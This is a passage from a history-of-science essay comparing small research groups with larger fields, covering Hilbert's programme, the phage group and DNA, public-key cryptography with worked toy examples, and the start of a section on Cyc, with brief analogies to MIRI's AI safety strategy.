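Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second. Gödel had already found it and submitted his paper for publication. The American logician Emil Post had apparently reached a form of incompleteness as early as 1922, but he was dissatisfied with part of his analysis and left it unpublished. If Gödel had never worked on the problem, someone else would probably have published the result before long.

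### Which part of the aim failed

In 1928 Hilbert still assumed that one formal system could settle every question of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem ended that hope, but mathematicians could still formalise the mathematics they use. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for ordinary mathematics, and computers now check proofs in formal systems, including proofs written by AI.

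The second theorem did more damage. If F can reproduce all finitary reasoning, any finitary proof that F is consistent could be carried out inside F, and no such proof exists. Gödel and Bernays at first left open whether some finitary methods might lie outside F, but by about 1934 almost everyone agreed that ordinary arithmetic could reproduce every method the group had accepted as finitary. Von Neumann, meanwhile, had found a counterexample to Ackermann's second procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*, Gödel said later that it was largely Alan Turing's exact definition of a formal system that convinced him he had refuted the programme.

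Kripke argues that Hilbert's group could have found the problem in its own claims. The group claimed that its method could turn any proof of a statement of the form "for every x there is a y" into a proof of a particular case for any chosen x. That claim is itself a statement of the same form. Suppose the system proves it, and the method is applied to that proof. The result is a proof of a particular case that refers to another such proof with a smaller code number, which refers to a smaller one still, and whole numbers cannot keep decreasing for ever. The oversight is more forgivable than it sounds because the group didn't have Gödel's code numbers, but nobody seems to have noticed the argument for decades afterwards.

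Some philosophers dispute the usual view that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem defeated Hilbert's programme. Michael Detlefsen argued that Gödel's formula is only one way to express a system's consistency, and that the system may be able to prove other formulas that express it. Such formulas exist, but they depend on unusual notions of proof that Hilbert probably would not have accepted.

### Gentzen and the relativised programmes

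A better defence is that a weaker form of the programme survived. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, a logician working in Hilbert's tradition, published a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is consistent. He measured the complexity of each formal proof using an ordering that continues past all the finite numbers up to a point called ε₀. He then showed how to simplify any supposed proof of a contradiction in steps, each of which lowers its complexity. Every descending sequence in this ordering ends, so the simplification must stop, and it stops at a kind of proof that cannot yield a contradiction.

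Gödel's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that all such sequences stop. Gentzen thought the principle was indisputable, but anyone who seriously doubts arithmetic may doubt it too. He had shown how much one must assume beyond arithmetic to prove arithmetic consistent. Later logicians measured many other theories in the same way, and this work became the core of proof theory.

They also asked how much of mathematics Hilbert's original standard can justify, and the answer is a surprisingly large part. For example, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool for studying infinite-dimensional spaces, can be proved in a system close to finitary arithmetic. Finitary arithmetic already proves every statement this system proves of the form "for every x there is a y", where the relation between x and y is checkable. Solomon Feferman argued that most, if not all, of the mathematics that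 scientists use can be justified in this general way, though some of the reductions go beyond strictly finitary methods. These results are a real achievement, but they justify mathematics piece by piece, and Hilbert had wanted to settle the matter once and for all.

### The decision problem and the definition of computation

Hilbert believed that every mathematical question has an answer that people can find. In the 1920s his group turned part of this belief into the decision problem, the task of finding a mechanical method to determine whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. Behmann, Bernays, Schönfinkel and Ackermann solved special cases.

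A positive solution to the whole problem required only a method that everyone could see was mechanical, but proving that no such method exists required an exact definition of a mechanical method. Alonzo Church at Princeton and Turing at Cambridge each supplied a definition in 1936, and Gödel had proposed another in 1934. Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of instructions. The three definitions turned out to be equivalent.

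Church and Turing both concluded that no such decision method exists. A later proof, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a very weak system of arithmetic with seven axioms. A sentence B is a theorem of that system exactly when "if the seven axioms hold, then B" is logically valid. A method for deciding validity would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of the system, but a variant of Gödel's argument shows that no mechanical method can do this.

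Turing also showed that a single machine of this kind can imitate any other if it has a description of that machine on its tape. Computer scientists still use his definition to say what a computer can and cannot do in principle, which makes it part of the foundation of their field.

### By-products and deadlines

Zach calls Hilbert's project "ultimately unsuccessful" and its impact on logic "enormous", and both judgements seem right. It failed for Hilbert, who wanted a guarantee of consistency, and for anyone worried by Brouwer's objections. But it was very useful to logicians and to the computer scientists who came later. Most other mathematicians lost nothing, because they had been working without a consistency proof and could continue to do so.

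The group's share of the credit for the theory of computation is less clear. Gödel, Church and Turing all worked elsewhere, but they took from Göttingen a set of questions precise enough to have definite answers and the formal logic in which to state them. Three people defined computation within about two years, which suggests that by 1934 the discovery was close for anyone working on those questions. Without Hilbert's group, though, far fewer people might have been asking them. The case is also weak evidence on whether small groups outpace larger fields, since Brouwer and Russell had few followers too.

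Hilbert could miss his goal without serious consequences because nothing depended on reaching it by a certain date. Ten years passed between the Hamburg talks and Gödel's paper, and another five before the definitions of computation. By contrast, if a group needs a particular theory before a rival builds something dangerous, a by-product helps only if it arrives in time and happens to bear on the same danger. Once published, it is also available to the rival. Programmers of every kind have used Turing's ideas, whereas MIRI, which later drew on the logic of Gödel's theorems, needed results that would make AI safer and not just more capable. A proof that the goal is impossible could still be valuable to a group with a deadline, but only if it left time for another plan.

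## The phage group and the structure of DNA

Hilbert had few competitors, but when the physicist Max Delbrück set out around 1940 to find how genes work, geneticists and biochemists in many laboratories wanted to know the same thing. Delbrück gathered a small group to study phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The group helped to found molecular biology, which explains living things in terms of their molecules. One of its younger members, James Watson, found the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953. But people outside the group had already shown that genes are made of DNA, and Watson and Crick's closest rivals were probably only months behind them.

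### Three people and seven viruses

Delbrück came to biology through the physicist Niels Bohr, who argued in a 1932 lecture that physics alone might not fully explain life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, both men wanted to understand how physics and biology complement each other, rather than reduce one to the other. Delbrück is also said to have hoped that studying life would reveal paradoxes like those behind quantum mechanics, and that these would lead to new laws of physics. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, finds only one other molecular biologist, Gunther Stent, who seems to have shared this hope.

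In 1937 Delbrück visited a leading laboratory for fruit-fly genetics and decided that even a fly was too complicated. Phages are much simpler, consisting of little more than protein and DNA, yet a single phage that infects a bacterium produces about 200 new ones in half an hour.

At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was working on phages in New York. Luria later thought they had probably been the only two people with their kind of interest in the subject. They began experiments together the next summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, and in 1943 they got to know Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), part of a memoir of Delbrück, records his joke that the group consisted of two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society".

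Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so they could not compare results. Delbrück negotiated the "phage treaty", under which everyone would work on the same seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect one strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, with an admission test in arithmetic and calculus. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) reports that about 130 people attended in the first ten years and that at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Eight people came to the group's first annual meeting in 1947, but later meetings drew hundreds.

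A drawback of the shared programme was that it neglected lysogeny, a condition in which some phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024), a review of a recent history, reports that the group left lysogeny out because it interfered with their agenda. André Lwoff took it up at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in about 1949.

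### Why jackpots point to mutation

When a phage attacks a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria usually survive, and their descendants are resistant to that phage. Félix d'Herelle and many others thought that contact with the phage caused the resistance. Macfarlane Burnet and others thought that chance mutations had already made a few bacteria resistant and that the phage killed the rest. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the phage. The question mattered well beyond phage research because many biologists doubted that bacteria had genes.

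Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found an indirect test. If every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving contact with the virus, the number of survivors should vary across similar cultures only by chance, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) should roughly equal the mean.

If mutations occur while the cultures grow, a bacterium that mutates just before the virus arrives contributes one resistant cell, but one that mutated ten generations earlier has about a thousand resistant descendants. Most cultures should therefore contain few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should contain a great many. Luria thought of this at a faculty dance in February 1943, when a colleague he was teasing for losing dimes in a slot machine hit the jackpot. Delbrück supplied the mathematics within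 about two weeks.

Luria first took ten samples from a single culture to check that his counting method added no variation. The mean was 16.7 resistant bacteria and the variance 15. He then grew 87 separate cultures, each from at most a few hundred bacteria. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. He found no resistant bacteria in 29 of the cultures, exactly one in 17, and hundreds in a few.

The empty cultures also gave an estimate of how often mutations happen. If m is the average number of mutations per culture, the share of cultures with no mutation should be e^(−m). That share was a third, so m was about 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 200 million new bacteria.

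In most of the experiments, the counts varied even more than the mutation theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück attributed this partly to unusually early mutations, which their approximation left out. The rival hypothesis fit the data much worse, predicting a variance of about 29 where they found 6,431.

This result is the group's best claim to have beaten a larger field. Luria and Delbrück thought that Burnet had come closest to settling the question, in 1929, but it was still open fourteen years later. Without them, someone else would probably have settled it within another fourteen years. In 1946 Edward Tatum and Joshua Lederberg, who did not belong to the group, showed that bacteria can recombine their genes, which would have drawn geneticists to bacteria anyway. The group was therefore perhaps a few years ahead. Its experiment also did not show what genes are made of.

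### DNA as the genetic material

Bacteriologists knew that something in dead bacteria of one type could give live bacteria of another type a new trait, which the live bacteria then passed on to their descendants. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, working at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, purified this "transforming principle" and identified it as DNA. Avery had spent his career studying the bacteria that cause pneumonia. In 1946 he and McCarty described how an enzyme that breaks down DNA destroys the effect.

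Most geneticists expected genes to be made of protein, which has about twenty kinds of building block. DNA has only four, and chemists believed these repeated in a fixed order, which would prevent DNA from carrying genetic information. Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of* quotes Delbrück calling DNA "so stupid a substance". Alfred Mirsky, a biochemist at Avery's institute, argued for several years that traces of protein might have remained after the purification.

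Scientists read Avery's paper, unlike Mendel's. According to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*, other scientists had cited it more than 300 times by 1954. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff read it and switched his laboratory to nucleic acids, the class of molecules that includes DNA. By 1950 he had shown that the proportions of DNA's four building blocks differ widely between species, so the blocks cannot simply repeat in equal amounts. Other biochemists found that egg and sperm cells, which have one set of chromosomes instead of two, also contain half as much DNA as other cells.

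The phage group's own evidence came from Hershey and Chase (1952). In *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, they showed that when a phage infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters the cell while most of its protein stays outside. They labelled phages with either radioactive sulphur, which is found in protein but not in DNA, or radioactive phosphorus, which is found in DNA. After letting the phages infect bacteria, they spun the bacteria in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever was still attached to the outside. This removed 75 percent of the sulphur but only 15 percent of the phosphorus, and the bacteria could still produce new phages. Those new phages contained less than 1 percent of the parents' radioactive sulphur but 30 percent or more of the radioactive phosphorus.

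Hershey and Chase cautiously wrote that the protein probably had no function in phage growth inside the cell and that the DNA had "some function", and they warned against drawing further chemical inferences. The National Library of Medicine considers their experiment less careful than Avery's, yet many biologists took it as the final confirmation. Qiao (2025), in *Nobel Avery Snub*, points out that Hershey and Chase's reference list omits Avery's team.

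Biologists probably found the claim that genes are made of DNA easier to accept in 1952 because Chargaff and others had made it plausible by then. The phage group's prestige may also have helped. The group was still eight years behind three researchers studying pneumonia bacteria on the question that mattered most to it.

### The race for the structure, 1951 to 1953

Watson did his doctorate under Luria. In 1951 he moved to the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where he met Crick, a physicist by training who was writing a thesis on proteins. Both wanted to know how the atoms in DNA are arranged, because the arrangement might explain how genes copy themselves.

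The best measurements came from King's College London, where Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin studied DNA separately and were on poor terms. They used X-ray diffraction, in which a fibre of DNA scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots whose positions and strengths constrain how the atoms can be arranged. A helix produces a cross-shaped pattern. Watson and Crick, who did no X-ray work on DNA themselves, built scale models and checked them against other people's results.

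Watson and Crick's first model, in late 1951, had three chains with the phosphate groups along the centre. Franklin saw at once that it was wrong, partly because it left no place for the large amount of water in DNA. Lawrence Bragg, the head of the Cavendish, told them to leave the problem to King's College London.

Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology, was the most formidable rival. In 1951 he had discovered a helix that occurs in many proteins, also by building models. The DNA model he and Robert Corey published in February 1953 repeated the Cambridge mistake of using three chains with the phosphates in the middle. Phosphate groups in DNA normally carry a negative charge, so they would push one another apart. Pauling and Corey attached a hydrogen atom to each group to cancel the charge, but without the charge DNA would not behave as an acid. They also had to rely on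 older, blurrier X-ray photographs than those at King's.

Watson and Crick saw Pauling's manuscript in late January and went back to work with Bragg's approval. Watson later wrote that they had up to six weeks before Pauling discovered his mistake and returned to the problem. A few days later Wilkins showed Watson an unusually clear X-ray picture, now known as Photo 51, which Franklin's student Raymond Gosling had taken. Genetics Unzipped's *Double (Helix) Trouble* describes how Wilkins showed the picture without asking Franklin, and how Crick saw measurements by Franklin and Gosling in a Medical Research Council report that his colleague Max Perutz passed on. Crick inferred from the symmetry in the report that the molecule has two chains running in opposite directions.

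The remaining problem was how the four bases, the parts of the building blocks that differ, fit together between the chains. Chargaff had found that DNA contains roughly equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. At the end of February Watson noticed that an adenine–thymine pair has the same shape as a guanine–cytosine pair, so either fits anywhere along the helix. The order of bases on one chain fixes the order on the other, so each chain can serve as a template for a new partner. On 25 April 1953 *Nature* published their paper together with two from King's, one by Wilkins and two colleagues and one by Franklin and Gosling.

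Hydrogen bonds, weak attractions that chemists already understood, hold each base pair together. Delbrück had found no new law of physics, and heredity turned out to depend on "the making and breaking of hydrogen bonds" (Rohn, 2006, *Remembering Max*). By then he was starting to study a fungus that grows towards light.

### How long the others would have needed

By March 1953 Franklin had worked out that DNA has two helical chains with the phosphates on the outside, but not how the bases pair. IFLScience's *The True Story of Rosalind Franklin Is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes the medical historian Howard Markel, who says Watson and Crick believed she would have solved the structure "in a few weeks". Markel also thinks they "absolutely would not" have solved it without her data. Watson's memoir, *The Double Helix*, gives the impression that their rivals were some months behind, or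 at most a year.

These estimates may be a little short. Franklin was about to leave King's and give up DNA, and Pauling needed better X-ray data. A structure without the pairing would also have had less effect, because the pairing is what suggests how genes copy themselves. But with Chargaff's ratios already published and good photographs in London, a delay of much more than a year or two seems very unlikely.

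Watson and Crick's discovery was therefore foundational, but it came only a little sooner than it would have without them. It is also weaker evidence about small and large groups than it might seem. Biochemistry was a large field, but few biochemists cared about the structure of the gene. The serious contenders to find the structure of DNA were two people in Cambridge, a few in London who were divided among themselves, and Pauling with a few colleagues in California, so a small group was bound to find it first.

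On the four tests, the 1943 result is the stronger case. A small, dedicated group settled a basic question that a larger field had failed to settle, probably several years early. A line of research on bacterial genetics followed, so the time gained was useful. But the group settled only that one question, and needed Avery, Chargaff and the X-ray laboratories for the rest of the theory.

### Whose discovery it was

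In 2023 the biologist Matthew Cobb and the historian Nathaniel Comfort disputed the usual story that Watson and Crick took Franklin's data without her knowledge. They drew on an overlooked letter and an unpublished magazine article, both from 1953; the article described the work as that of two teams. The University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023) summarises their case that Franklin was "an equal contributor" and not a victim. According to Chemistry World, they also argue that Franklin would have assumed Perutz was sharing her report with his Cambridge colleagues, which would explain why she never asked how Watson and Crick had reached their model.

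This is reasonable evidence that Franklin expected the report to circulate, but not that she agreed to how Watson and Crick used it. If Cobb and Comfort are right, the discovery was the work of two loosely collaborating laboratories, not of a pair who got there ahead of everyone else. Either way, Watson and Crick depended on measurements that another laboratory had taken years to learn how to make.

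Participants have also argued over which school founded molecular biology. Stent, who had joined Delbrück's group in the late 1940s, claimed that the group was the field's main origin. John Kendrew, who worked out the structure of the protein myoglobin at Cambridge, replied that the field came from both the American phage workers, who had studied how genes carry information, and a British school that had studied the shapes of large molecules. The discovery of the double helix combined the two approaches, since Watson came from the phage group and Crick from the British school.

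Kendrew's version fits the events of 1953 better than Stent's, but each man was promoting his own school. Olby thinks that even crediting both schools leaves out plant virus researchers and the biochemists who supplied many of the techniques. Stent and Watson helped edit the best-known early history of the subject, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), which Arun describes as a collection of essays celebrating Delbrück.

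## Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

In the mid-1970s, a few academics in California and Massachusetts discovered public-key cryptography without knowing that three employees of a British intelligence agency had discovered it first. The laboratories racing for the structure of DNA, by contrast, mostly knew about one another. Public-key cryptography solved the basic problem of how two people who have never met can communicate privately when someone else hears everything they send. It now protects card payments and most other private traffic on the internet.

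### Why it looked impossible

Conventional ciphers rely on a secret key that the sender and recipient must agree on beforehand, traditionally by courier or registered mail. If any two members of a network may want to talk privately, every pair needs its own key, so n members need n(n − 1)/2 keys. A thousand members need about half a million keys, and a million members need almost 500 billion.

A network can avoid this by setting up a central office that shares one key with each member and issues a new key for each conversation. But then everyone has to trust the office, and a burglar or a court order could expose them all.

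Communicating securely without first sharing a secret seemed hopeless, because the recipient appears to have no advantage over an eavesdropper who knows the whole system and hears every message. James Ellis, a cryptographer at Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), thought so too in the 1960s, when the armed forces were struggling to manage their keys. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for "something so clearly impossible".

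### A key exchange with small numbers

The recipient can invent a number and never send it, which the argument does not account for. Diffie and Hellman published a method that uses such a number in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). For example, Alice and Bob might openly agree on the prime number 23 and the base 5.

1. Alice secretly picks 7. She works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23, and sends Bob the remainder, 17.
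2. Bob secretly picks 3. He works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23, and sends Alice the remainder, 10.
3. Alice raises Bob's 10 to the power 7 and divides by 23. The remainder is 14.
4. Bob raises Alice's 17 to the power 3 and divides by 23. The remainder is again 14.

They get the same answer because both have found the remainder of 5²¹, Alice as (5³)⁷ and Bob as (5⁷)³. They can now use 14 as the key for an ordinary cipher.

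An eavesdropper has the numbers 23, 5, 17 and 10. Multiplying 17 by 10 gives the remainder of 5¹⁰, which doesn't help. The obvious way to get 14 is to find which power of 5 leaves the remainder 17, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. The remainders of successive powers of 5 run 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, 17, so a wrong guess doesn't show whether to try a higher or lower power, as it would with ordinary powers, which keep getting larger.

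Here the eavesdropper needs at most 22 guesses, but the work grows very quickly with the size of the prime. For a prime of about 200 binary digits, Diffie and Hellman calculated that Alice and Bob could compute a power by repeated squaring with at most 400 multiplications. The best method Diffie and Hellman knew for reversing this calculation took about 10³⁰ operations. They had not proved that a faster method was impossible, and mathematicians later found faster ones, so users needed longer primes.

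### The public discovery, 1974 to 1977

Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley with no background in cryptography, was the first of the academics to make progress. While taking a course in computer security in the autumn of 1974, he wondered how two parties could restore private communication after an intruder had learned everything stored at both ends. He could not prove it was impossible, and within a few days he had a method.

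In Merkle's scheme, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles. Each contains a different key, encrypted weakly enough for Bob to recover it by trial and error. Bob solves one at random and uses its key to encrypt a test message, and Alice tries her million keys until she finds the one that fits. An eavesdropper, who can't tell which puzzle Bob chose, has to solve half of them on average. Diffie (1988) estimated in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that sending the puzzles, solving one and identifying the key would take about a minute each, while an eavesdropper with similar equipment would need about a year. This is a small margin by cryptographic standards, because the eavesdropper's work grows only as the square of Alice and Bob's.

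Merkle's lecturer did not understand the proposal, and Merkle dropped the course. In August 1975 he sent a paper to *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, and he describes the response in *Public-Key Cryptography*. An anonymous expert replied that the paper was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The editor, Susan Graham (1975), was bothered that he cited no earlier literature, although there was none to cite. She also asked, more reasonably, what would stop an eavesdropper from putting many code-breakers to work on the puzzles at once. The journal published the paper in April 1978.

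Whitfield Diffie, working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, reached the problem independently in the spring of 1975. He also wanted a digital signature, which anyone could check but only one person could produce. He saw that a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret "trap door" would solve both problems. Each person could publish the function as a public key and keep the trap door as a private key. Diffie had no practical example of such a function.

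He and Hellman circulated a paper on the idea, and a copy reached Merkle, who wrote to Hellman in February 1976. Merkle's version of the problem was potentially simpler because it left out signatures and required only a shared key. In May, Hellman found the exchange described above. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, Hellman (2002) says the exchange should also carry Merkle's name.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) read Diffie and Hellman's paper and spent several months looking for the missing function. Rivest proposed ideas, Adleman attacked them, and Shamir did some of each. In the spring of 1977 they found the system now called RSA, which works as follows with very small primes:

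1. The recipient multiplies 5 by 11 and publishes the product, 55, with the exponent 7.
2. To send the message 2, the sender works out 2⁷ = 128, divides by 55, and transmits the remainder, 18.
3. The recipient raises 18 to the power 23 and divides by 55. The remainder is 2, the original message.

The recipient found the private exponent, 23, from the two primes. Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results gives 4 × 10 = 40, and 23 works because multiplying it by the public exponent, 7, gives 161, which is one more than a multiple of 40. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can do the same, but factoring the product of two 100-digit primes was far beyond the computers of 1977.

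Merkle's other system hid messages in the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. He offered $100 to anyone who could break it, and Shamir collected the money in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version, and paid it in 1984.

### Working against a state monopoly

Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Most of the expertise belonged to government agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA). When Hellman took up the subject, most of his colleagues told him that he was crazy to compete with an agency that had been spending heavily on it for decades, and that the government would classify anything good he found.

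In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that such publications might break arms export laws. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that the university's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court convicted him, "we can't go to jail for you". At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers in place of his student co-authors, Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, because the lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. The students stood beside him on the stage.

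Nobody was prosecuted. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a law restricting cryptographic research but failed to get one, and settled for a voluntary review of papers before publication. The agency had earlier reviewed and approved the application for the grant that paid for Rivest's work, because the wording was so general that nobody at the NSA "spot[ted] the threat". After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

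### The secret discovery at GCHQ

An American report from 1944 changed Ellis's mind. In it, an unknown engineer at Bell Telephone proposed a way to protect telephone calls. The recipient adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker's voice for anyone listening in. Because the recipient knows exactly what the noise was, they can then subtract it. The speaker needs no key. Ellis saw that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption, and he wondered whether written messages could be protected in a similar way. The answer came to him in bed one night, and the proof took a few minutes.

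Ellis's January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, describes a scheme with three enormous look-up tables, which the eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The recipient then uses this entry and the original number to look up the message in the third table. Because the entries are in random order, the eavesdropper can only search, and a message of about 20 letters has some 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis had shown only that a solution existed in theory. He admitted that his number theory was weak and left the practical methods to others.

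Clifford Cocks described a public-key encryption scheme in November 1973, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The recipient multiplies two primes and sends the product, N, to the sender, who raises the message to the power N, modulo N. This is RSA with N as the encryption exponent.

In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson described a method that uses powers and remainders to pass a message back and forth three times. Ellis writes that Williamson later found a simpler method, essentially identical to Diffie and Hellman's exchange. But Williamson did not write it up until August 1976, three months after Hellman had thought of it. The records therefore show that GCHQ had a clear lead of about three and a half years over RSA, but its lead on the simpler exchange depends on Ellis's memory that Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

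Williamson (1976) also expressed doubts in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, where he attributed his delay partly to having "come to doubt the whole theory", since he could not prove that his method was secure. He estimated that one exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes. He still described putting the idea into practice as a possibility, which suggests that GCHQ had not yet done it.

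In his history for the NSA, *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner reports that Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's first paper and wrote in July 1976 that the two had little idea how to make public-key cryptography work. By then they had submitted their key exchange to a journal. In October an NSA official wrote a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". GCHQ nevertheless said nothing in public about its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

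### Who was ahead of whom

Merkle, Diffie and Hellman discovered public-key cryptography before anyone else who was free to publish, but this was a small field because the state had discouraged people from entering it. They also reached the idea before most professional cryptographers, including the expert who rejected Merkle's paper. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson reached it before them, and seem to have owed little to the size of the organisation around them. At each stage, one person had the idea. The case is good evidence that a handful of people can found a subject, but much weaker evidence that small groups beat large ones, because the group that came first was also small.

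Two small groups, unaware of each other, found much the same methods within a few years, and Merkle and Diffie had each found the problem separately. This multiple discovery suggests that any one of these people was ahead by a few years at most. Without the Stanford paper, though, Merkle's work might have continued to be rejected, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman would have had no published problem to solve.

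Secrecy can also distort the historical record. Diffie and Hellman wrote in 1976 that amateurs had made most innovations in cipher design, citing Thomas Jefferson as an example. They could count only the innovations they knew about, and Cocks's method had been in GCHQ's secret files for three years. There may be more such cases. The NSA's director later claimed that his agency had found public-key cryptography in the 1960s, but according to Diffie, nobody ever offered public evidence.

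### What the secret lead was worth

GCHQ's discovery had little visible effect outside the agencies. Academics and companies built the public systems from the published papers, and would have done so without Ellis's idea. Ellis reportedly told Diffie years later that "you people made much more of it than we did" (*So who invented public key encryption?*, 2019).

Secrecy made sense given what the agencies wanted. Ellis argued that cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it, and the NSA wanted foreign governments to go on using ciphers it could break. Ellis also declined to discuss applications, so GCHQ may have used the methods later. But GCHQ could not stop others from finding them, and it gave up the help that publication would have brought. It took almost four years for someone with the right number theory to take up Ellis's idea, compared with two years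 for Diffie's, because strangers at MIT could read about Diffie's.

Yudkowsky had wanted MIRI to keep its best insights private too, and MIRI made non-disclosure its default in 2018. Secrecy may suit a group that intends to build the safe system itself, but one that hopes to supply theory to a larger developer has to share it with that developer at some point, or its lead will be of as little use as GCHQ's.

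The public lead also took a long time to matter commercially. Hellman had expected heavy demand within five to ten years, but it took about twice as long, so a delay of a year or two in 1976 might not have mattered much to trade. It would probably have mattered more to the theory of cryptography, which grew quickly once academics had something to work on.

Diffie and Hellman had hoped that mathematical proof would replace the old practice of trusting a cipher until someone broke it. In the late 1970s Michael Rabin designed a variant of RSA and proved that anyone who could routinely decrypt its messages could also factor the number used as its public key. This had a drawback, because an attacker who tricked the owner into decrypting chosen messages could use the answers to find the factors. Cryptographers therefore needed to define exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a break.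 In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed that an encrypted message should give an eavesdropper no practical help in working out anything about its contents, apart from their length. They proved that one system meets this standard if a certain problem in number theory is hard. Williamson had wanted an unconditional guarantee, but proofs from a stated assumption became the normal way to justify a new system.

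## Two dedicated groups in AI: Cyc and the neural network researchers

Researchers trying to give a computer common sense or eyesight may work for decades without knowing whether their approach is sound, whereas Diffie and Hellman could check within minutes that both parties to their exchange ended up with the same key. Two groups in AI took this risk on approaches outside the mainstream of their field. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 and led it until he died in 2023. He wanted to write down common-sense knowledge in logic until a program knew enough to learn by itself. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of weights (the strengths of the connections between simple units). Cyc never began to learn as Lenat had hoped, but neural networks became the dominant approach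 in AI.

### Why Lenat wanted to write common sense down

In the early 1980s the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists. They failed badly outside their specialty. A medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles because it had reddish spots. Lenat's own programs had a different weakness. One of them, Eurisko, helped him win a 1981 space-battle game tournament with a very odd fleet, but it stopped finding anything new once it had used up the rules of thumb it started with.

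In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that AI programs of every kind lacked general knowledge. When people run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on common sense or on an analogy with an unrelated subject. A doctor who is stuck might think of a disease as an invading army and try to contain it. People also learn mostly by comparing new things with things they already know, so a program that knew more should learn more easily. Lenat expected that after people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the program could acquire the rest by reading on its own.

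One of the project's test cases was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. A program needs several rules to work this out: people react only to events they know about, they have to be alive to know about anything, and news of famous people tends to reach their enemies.

Lenat and his colleagues planned to encode one example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of article in an encyclopaedia, then hire lightly trained staff to work through a one-volume encyclopaedia of about 30,000 articles. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade. They also wrote down some signs of failure. In 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.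 If they were nowhere near covering every kind of article after a few years, they would need to "rethink the entire project".

### Forty years of forecasts

According to Stanford Magazine, a consortium of American companies worried about Japanese competition paid for the first ten years. In their midterm report, *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might be finished in another five years. They hoped that by about 2000 nobody would think of owning a computer without Cyc. Five years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about a million handwritten axioms, but the program still could not educate itself. By 2001 the project had used roughly 500 person-years and $50 million. Lenat then predicted that volunteers on the internet would help bring Cyc to 100 million assertions by 2007, which he thought was about as many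 as a typical person knows.

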